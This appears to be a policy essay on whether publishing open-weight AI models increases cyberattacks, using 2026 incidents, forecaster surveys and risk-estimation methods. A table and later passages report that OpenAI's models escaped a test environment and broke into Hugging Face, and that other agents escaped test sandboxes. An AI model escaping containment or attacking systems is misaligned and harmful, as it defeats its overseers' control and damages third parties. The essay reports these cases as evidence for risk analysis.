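The quiet ended on 21 October, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Together the flaws let an attacker take control of a server without a password. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching that followed. Many operators, including government agencies and news organisations, took their sites offline that day. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they did so as a precaution, so the shutdowns do not show that anyone had hacked those sites.

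Some attacks were real. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and that mass activity began soon after they did. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries, and links the attacks to hackers from China. A serious flaw in the software-development platform GitLab added to the alarm, and people began to talk of "Black October". At the end of the month, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind on record.

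There were many other incidents in October and November. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list break-ins at the password manager 1Password and the US Air Force's Cloud One, and an attack on LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models. They also list a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage and a halt to American flights, but attribute the halt to a router upgrade.

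Lambert returned to his argument on 30 October and largely stood by it, but was "nervous about it". He regretted not having said what he meant by "fine", and now expected a period of expensive, hard work as the industry changed how it builds and maintains software. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. He also doubted that cryptocurrency was a good place to look for new harm, because it has a long history of thefts.

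One of Lambert's examples shows why the experiment needed rules from the start. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert thought this looked like the system working, but someone who had warned of disaster could count the same strain as harm. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody had agreed beforehand which one would apply.

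### Which attacks involved a model

An attack that happens after a model's release may be unrelated to it. To connect an attack to an open-weight model, investigators have to establish that the attackers used AI and then identify which model they used.

The Binance theft shows how easily people can assume the connection. On 30 October, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a commentator's view that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance published its own account four days later. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company traces the breach to June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The attackers also held fake job interviews, compromised several employees' devices and got into one of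 Binance's internal AI tools.

In this account, the attackers used AI as bait and compromised an AI system. The methods Binance lists do not include using a model to carry out the attack. The attackers had begun more than two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so they did not need it to get in. They might have used some model later to write messages or study stolen code, but that is speculation.

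The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). North Korea denies it. If the FBI is right, the thieves were skilled and well funded, and Saxe argues that such attackers gain little from a better tool. Binance says it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026.

AI's part in PHP2Shell is clearer, but the evidence concerns the researchers who found and tested the flaws. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said frontier models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit. AI also helped defenders test the fixes. *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (Information Age, 2026) says AI discovered the flaws. That does not show how the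 attackers of 17 October learned of them. They might have found the flaws with or without a model of their own, or heard about them from someone involved in the repair.

| Event | Responsible | Established role of AI | Attackers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models, during a test | The models carried out the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, both closed |
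| PHP2Shell attacks, from 17 October | Hackers from China, in some cases | Researchers used it to build an exploit and test fixes | Not established |
| Binance theft, October | TraderTraitor, according to the FBI | Bait for an engineer, and an internal tool that attackers compromised | Not established |
| Halt to American flights, November | No attacker; a router upgrade went wrong | None | None |

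The one attack in the table with a known model came before GLM-5.3 and involved closed models. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that the defenders in that case used an open-weight model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, mentions that Anthropic and independent researchers had also revealed agents escaping from test environments that summer. Developers recognise attacks by their own models because they have the logs, so this record is weak evidence of which models criminals prefer.

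The accounts of PHP2Shell and Binance contain no evidence that attackers used GLM-5.3. They also don't show whether the model made some of the autumn's smaller break-ins easier.

### What a quiet period is worth

Suppose one person believes that publishing models like GLM-5.3 leads to an average of two severe attacks a year, and another believes it leads to one every two years. These rates are invented. If attacks happen at random times, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate. The likelihood ratio for a quiet period is therefore:

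> e^(−2t) / e^(−0.5t) = e^(−1.5t)

Lambert wrote after 39 days, or 0.107 years, which gives a ratio of 0.85. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have lowered their confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 46%. Even this small drop assumes that investigators trace every such attack to its model. If they trace 30%, the ratio is 0.95 and confidence falls only to 49%.

The table starts from 50% confidence in the higher rate and shows what remains if no attack comes to light.

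| Quiet period | Every attack traced | 30% of attacks traced |
|---|---|---|
| 39 days | 46% | 49% |
| 94 days (to 30 November) | 40% | 47% |
| 1 year | 18% | 39% |
| 3 years | 1% | 21% |

A single traced attack within the 39 days would have moved opinion much further. It would have been 3.4 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, raising confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 77%. With 30% tracing, confidence would have risen to 79%, almost the same, because poor tracing makes a traced attack rarer under both rates. People who expect little harm therefore have to wait years for the strong support that people who expect a lot could get in a day.

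The calculation also favors Lambert by assuming that attacks become known immediately. The Binance campaign ran from June to October before the theft. If each attack took 30 days to become known, only attacks from the first nine of his 39 days would have been known by the end, and confidence would have stayed at 49% even with perfect tracing. Attackers also need time to set up a new model and learn to use it, so the rate of attacks may start low and rise.

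Even a full year without a traced attack would not rule out the higher rate. If traced attacks average three a year, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−3), or 5%, so a year with none puts the usual 95% upper bound at about three traced attacks a year. If investigators trace only 30% of attacks, that bound is compatible with ten severe attacks a year. Lambert was right that the warnings were becoming testable, but too little time had passed to test them properly.

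### A better test

Researchers could learn more from a release by planning before it, and developers now give them a chance to do so. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast recorded with the model evaluator Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) says that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November, after about two weeks of exclusive access. Two weeks is long enough for researchers to publish what they will count and what result would change their minds.

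The plan could name three monthly counts:

- flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, in a fixed list of widely used programs;
- attacks that cost a victim at least $100 million or stop an essential service for a day;
- serious flaws that defenders find with an open-weight model and repair.

A panel that does not know the release dates should judge the borderline cases. It should also keep a separate count of outages that hurried repairs cause. That count is needed to test the argument by Nanos and colleagues that so far "the cure has been worse than the disease".

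The plan also needs a comparison, because attacks may be increasing anyway. Researchers could get one by replaying each exploited flaw. They would give the open-weight model the pre-attack software, without internet access, and see whether it could find and exploit the flaw. PHP2Shell would be a good first case. If GLM-5.3 could build that exploit from the old PHP code, attackers could have built it with the published weights. If it failed after many well-funded attempts, GLM-5.3 probably contributed little to those attacks.

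Repeating this for every flaw would separate the flaws the model can exploit from those it cannot. If the weights help attackers, attacks should rise faster on the flaws the model can exploit. The following numbers are invented.

| Attacks in the three months | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using flaws the open-weight model can exploit | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Using flaws it cannot exploit | 50 | 55 | +10% |

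Without the release, the first row might also have grown by 10%, to 44, so the release appears to have added 16 attacks, or 36%. But the counts are small, so the 95% interval for that effect runs from a 22% decrease to a 137% increase. If five releases each produced the same counts, the interval would narrow to an increase of 6% to 75%, and chance would no longer be a likely explanation.

Getting five separate results is difficult. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. For the last three, the three months after one release overlap the three months before the next. Researchers would have to analyse all the releases together and estimate how much each gain in capability added, which would make the interval wider than the calculation suggests.

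New or newly available closed models could also have contributed to a rise in attacks in October. Anthropic opened its restricted models to more security professionals on 6 October. In the same month, Lambert and Brand placed two new Claude models and Meta's Muse Wonder Full above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just below it. Comparing the two kinds of flaw only partly solves this problem. A strong closed model should help attackers with both kinds, but the flaws that an open-weight model can exploit are probably the easier ones, and every tool makes easy flaws even easier to exploit.

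Developers could make the test much stronger by publishing weights on a randomly chosen date. A company that already withholds weights for safety tests could wait a random two to ten weeks before publishing, once the tests had found no reason to stop. If attacks on the flaws its model can exploit rose soon after publication whatever the date, neither closed releases nor general trends would explain the rise well. A company competing for customers may not want to wait ten weeks, but a government or foundation could pay it for the delay.

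The counts should also cover companies that host modified models. Lambert and Brand link to two services that sell access to "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models with their refusals removed. Such services could bring in amateurs who can't afford the hardware to run the models themselves, and the companies can see what their customers ask for.

### What forecasters expected

Expert forecasts can cover events too rare for such a test. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of its survey on several kinds of harm, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

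One question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave a probability of 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

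Combining the experts' two figures gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, or about 3% a year. At that rate, any three months have about a 99% chance of passing without one, so an autumn without one is no reason to doubt these forecasts. The threshold is also very high. The loss in the Binance theft was only about a sixteenth of the amount required, so the theft would not have counted even if AI had been responsible.

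The survey also asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. The experts' median forecasts depended on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the forecast, losses by 2031 are 52% higher with rapid AI progress. Many respondents expected AI-assisted deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the increase. Open-weight models can help with such scams too, but tests of whether a model can build exploits do not measure that risk.

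A single event can also distort a total. In the 2026 row, the two forecasts differ by $6 billion, less than the thieves took from Binance. If the FBI includes that theft in its figure, the theft alone could move losses from the slow forecast to the rapid one, even though it has no established link to an attacker's model. A count of cases, or the median loss, would be less sensitive to one theft.

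The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed, but it would not have counted anyway because the models had already been released. The question does not distinguish open releases from closed ones.

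Some of the forecasts concern the fear of concentrated power. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. People on both sides of the dispute over open weights could cite that number, because the survey did not ask whether publishing models would raise or lower it.

The same is true of every forecast in the survey. Its scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, but not in whether developers publish weights. A person could therefore accept all the numbers and still believe that open release increases the losses, reduces them or makes no difference. The survey also closed before Z.ai published GLM-5.2. If the institute asked the same questions again, changes in the answers would show how much events since then had changed expert opinion, but not whether that opinion had become more accurate.

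*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Distributors matter especially for open weights, which mostly reach users through sites such as Hugging Face. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

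Predicting how an attack will occur is different from predicting whether publishing a model's weights makes one more likely. If someone correctly predicted that the first attackers would use an open-weight model, that would be only weak evidence against publication if most people used open-weight models by then, or if a closed model would have given the same help. Nobody can score such a prediction until an attack happens, so it is of little use to a government that has to decide beforehand.

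### Three missing questions

Forecasters could address publication directly if someone asked them to. Each question needs a rule that decides the answer without further argument.

**Will attackers use an open-weight model in an attack that does at least $100 million of damage during 2027?** The answer is yes if, by 30 June 2028, a government agency or an independent security firm names the model and describes direct evidence, such as model files or logs from the attackers' machines. Agent software alone does not count, nor does a guess based on the style of the code. The extra six months allow for slow investigations. Forecasters should answer the same question about closed models, since a high probability for both would suggest that AI itself matters more than whether the model is open.

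**How many flaws will attackers exploit before a fix exists in the six months after the next big advance in exploit-building?** Forecasters give one number for the case where the developer publishes the model's weights and another for the case where it does not. Only the forecast for the case that happens is scored. An advance counts if AISI or CAISI finds that the new model builds at least 25% more working exploits than GLM-5.3 on the same test. The developer has 60 days to publish the weights, and the six months start when those days end. The count comes from a public catalogue chosen in advance.

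The difference between the two numbers would reflect more than the effect of publication. A developer may publish only when its safety tests look reassuring, and forecasters would take that into account. Asking them to assume a particular test result in both cases would remove some of this bias.

**Will maintainers release fixes during 2027 for at least 1,000 serious flaws that people found with open-weight models?** A fix counts only if the maintainers' security notice names the model. An independent reviewer would pick 50 of the fixes at random and try to find the same flaws with a closed model that was on general sale at the time. If the closed model found 45 of them, a yes to the question would be evidence that AI helps defenders, but not that they needed published weights.

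## Claims that available evidence cannot settle

Part of the dispute would remain unresolved even if researchers ran every trial, count and survey proposed so far. The physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, called a question trans-scientific if people can state it in the language of science but science cannot answer it. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, which would take about 8 billion mice to test directly with 95% confidence.

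### What stands in the way

Some events are too rare for researchers to compare how often they happen with and without published weights. For example, nobody has used AI to kill a million people.

Available evidence cannot show whether open-weight models have made computers safer overall, because no one can observe what 2026 would have been like if no developer had published weights. Comparing software that GLM-5.3 can attack with software it can't would isolate part of the effect, but would miss anything that affects both kinds, such as people who took up hacking because the models were free.

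Other evidence would come too late, because whether a model is safe to publish depends on what people later do with it, and by then nobody can withdraw it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer a model in closed form first, and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. This provides some evidence before the weights are published, but the closed version has safeguards and monitoring that the open one would lack, so the absence of harm is better evidence about the closed model than about the open one.

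Claims about distant political outcomes are even harder to settle. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that argued for withholding some weights, also said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. To test this, researchers would have to watch governments and companies for decades, and would see only one outcome. Weinberg thought social scientists could sometimes predict how large groups behave on average, but could not predict single events with anything like the precision of physics.

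Finally, some value judgements look like factual claims, such as "the risk of open release is acceptable." Two people can agree that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 and disagree about whether to accept it. Weinberg separated fact from value in a dispute over whether the US should build a supersonic airliner. He considered the link between sunlight and skin cancer settled, the effect of the plane's exhaust on the ozone layer partly a matter for research, and the decision to build the plane a matter for politics.

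### How a tiny chance can dominate the total

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that expected harms (probability times damage) can be added, so one total can cover both common attacks and a very rare disaster.

As an invented example, suppose that publishing the most capable weights leads to 20 extra successful attacks a year, each doing $10 million of damage, and helps defenders avert $250 million of damage a year. Publishing then prevents a net $50 million of damage a year. But suppose it also adds a small chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with roughly $100 billion, so this disaster would be equivalent to about 1.2 million deaths.

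| Added yearly chance of the disaster | Expected damage from it, per year | Net effect of publishing, per year | Chance of 50 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Prevents $50 million | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | Prevents $40 million | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Causes $950 million | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Causes $9.95 billion | 95% |

Publishing a model does net harm if it raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than 1 in 200,000 a year. Fifty years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone decide whether it does. Such a record would be almost certain if the added chance were one in a million a year, and almost as certain if it were one in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.005. Ruling out an added chance of one in 10,000 a year with 95% confidence would take nearly 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would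 have changed beyond recognition long before then.

Nuclear engineers can learn faster because they have many reactors to observe, while the effects of open weights can be observed in only one world. Five hundred reactors provide 500 reactor-years of experience every year. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* notes that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors ran for some 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt. If the chance of a melt were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would be only a 22% chance of a run that long without one, so engineers could reject that rate with 78% confidence.

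Calculation is an imperfect substitute for experience. A 1975 study put the median chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implied about a 3% chance of one within 700 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 700. Weinberg attributes most of the discrepancy to differences between that reactor and those in the study. An analyst estimating the risk of a new AI model faces the same problem, since the model may differ from those already studied.

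A huge disaster may not dominate total expected harm if it is improbable enough. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes an estimate that the worst reactor meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. That adds only 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year. For open-weight models, nobody can show whether the probability of a disaster is high enough for it to dominate the total.

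### Which claims could become testable

A letter replying to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The dispute over open weights includes both kinds, as well as questions that are answerable today but only with data that companies keep private.

| Claim | Why outsiders cannot test it today | What could change that |
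|---|---|---|
| The risk of open release is acceptable | In principle: it is a value judgement | Nothing, though people could state what chance they would accept |
| The world would be safer now if nobody had published weights | In principle: there is only one history | Nothing for the whole claim, though randomly timed releases could test parts of it |
| Published weights help novices more than protected closed models do | For now: nobody has run the trial | A trial with three groups |
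| Attackers are moving to open-weight models | For now: investigators rarely identify the model | Better forensic tools |
| Monitoring stops most misuse of closed models | Withheld data: developers have the records | Published figures, or access for an auditor |

The last claim could become testable soonest, because the records already exist. Developers have some good reasons for keeping them secret, including their customers' privacy and the risk of teaching attackers how to avoid detection. A government institute could inspect the records in confidence and publish only the totals. The totals would include only the misuse that monitoring had caught, so the institute would also need to plant fake attackers and see how many the developer found.

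Tracing where an open-weight model came from and how people use it requires new methods. Casper and colleagues list this work, called model provenance and forensics, among the field's open technical problems.

Claims can also become harder to test over time. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can use them to reconstruct how an attacker worked. If nobody counts attacks before a model's release, researchers can't establish a baseline afterwards.

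Researchers will probably remain unable to test estimates of the overall chance of a mass-casualty attack, but they can test some of the factors that contribute to it. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a report by scientists who advise the US government, concludes that nobody can validate a model that predicts events which have never happened. It recommends working on smaller, well-defined, testable parts of the problem. Novices' success rate at a laboratory task is one such part.

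### Precaution or the burden of proof

People who favour withholding weights conclude that a developer should wait when it can't measure a risk and can't undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access and deferring publication wherever developers cannot make access safe.

The best reply is that restriction may also have irreversible effects. Commey allows for one-time losses under controlled access, such as a faction gaining political control of the system, but the paper's baseline sets these losses at zero. Suppose that keeping the best models closed adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that some government uses them to make its rule permanent, and that people consider this as bad as the $10 trillion disaster. The two risks then cancel out, and the calculation no longer supports withholding. Nobody can show that either probability is larger.

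Someone who favours precaution could answer that a slide into tyranny takes many steps, which people can notice and resist, while a single upload releases a model. How much this difference matters depends on how readily governments and companies give up control once they have it. Waiting also achieves little if another developer soon publishes an equally capable model.

People who favour publishing model weights put the burden of proof on those who would restrict it. They can point to researchers who need the weights and customers who save money, while the catastrophe remains hypothetical. On this view, a government should not forbid something useful when the evidence is as incomplete as Kapoor and colleagues found it to be in 2024. Weinberg's point about environmental hazards supports them. No finite experiment can prove anything completely harmless, so developers who had to prove their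 models harmless could never publish them.

But the other side can also face a burden of proof it cannot meet. Fifty years without a disaster would be 99.5% likely even if publishing did great expected harm, so the lack of a disaster is no reason to think the risk is small. If only an actual catastrophe counted as proof, it would come too late to be useful. Advocates of publishing can instead accept indirect evidence, such as a trial in which novices do much better with an unprotected model.

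Either rule is reasonable only if its supporters say in advance what evidence would satisfy it. *Beyond the Binary* asks for concrete, testable safety criteria for release decisions. A government could likewise name the trial result that would justify a restriction. Choosing the threshold would still be a value judgement, but people could argue about a number instead of the burden of proof.

Weinberg suggested using formal hearings to settle factual questions that science can't answer. Each side would question the other's experts before a board, which would then decide. American regulators already licensed reactors this way, and the board needed "reasonable assurance" of safety rather than certainty. Weinberg cites the lawyer Harold Green's objection that the public's representatives usually know less than the applicant's. Hearings would also be too slow for open weights, because most models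 would lose their lead before a year-long hearing ended.

### Partial remedies

In *structured expert judgement*, specialists give probabilities and reasons step by step. A forecast by a commission set up by the US Congress shows why the structure is needed. In December 2008 the commission reported that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complains that in over 100 pages the commission never explained how it reached this conclusion, beyond having talked to many experts. The forecast was also hard to score, because it applied only if countries failed to take urgent action, as Physics Today's *Preventing an attack* (2009) reports. If no attack came, the commission could credit such action.

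Showing the steps behind an estimate helps readers find where experts disagree, but it does not make the experts agree. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and came to very different conclusions. Forecasters can also build a good record on common events, but that record does not show whether they can accurately estimate a chance of one in 10,000.

*Scenario methods* address disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional attack. In the scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. The paper proposes that one group write similarly detailed stories about AI and a separate group of insurance underwriters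 estimate each one's probability and cost. The groups would repeat the process and publish the results.

An analyst who relies only on past events will miss part of the risk:

> Missed expected loss per year = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

The expected annual loss the analyst would have missed is (1 − π)λξ, where λ is how often the imagined event would happen per year, ξ is the average loss per event, and π is the chance that the analyst would have considered it anyway. If the event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, and there was a 20% chance that the analyst would have considered it, the missed loss is 0.8 × 0.001 × $50 billion = $40 million a year.

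Because the groups are separate, sceptical underwriters can give a vivid story a very low probability, but there are no real losses to check their estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may prefer dramatic or familiar stories, and that attackers might learn from the stories. They warn that regulators should not impose the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined a world-ending scenario. To inform the dispute over open weights, underwriters would have to price each story twice, once with the weights published and once with them withheld, and the difference between the two estimates could easily be smaller than the error in either.

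*Small events and near misses* are easier to count than disasters. Seismologists use the frequency of small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur, and *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) applies related techniques to terrorism. With a similar method, JASON calculated about a 7% chance per decade of another attack somewhere in the world as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York. The calculation assumes that large attacks have much the same causes as small ones. JASON warned that a weapon terrorists had not yet used, such as a nuclear bomb, could make the true chance much higher.

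The same warning applies to AI. A record of thefts and ransomware attacks might help predict a larger theft, but it is little help in predicting an engineered virus. Near misses have a similar limit. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which showed that such an escape was possible, but not how many escapes to expect for each one that does serious damage.

*Proxy measures* stand in for harm that nobody can observe directly. Tse and colleagues propose "yellow lines", early warning signs that require a developer to strengthen its safety measures. A developer can check for them before releasing a model, while it can still decide not to. They are less useful after release because copies and modified versions are hard to trace. A proxy also has to track the harm. If novices' success in the laboratory doubled, the risk of an epidemic might double too, or it might barely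 change because few of them would attempt an attack.
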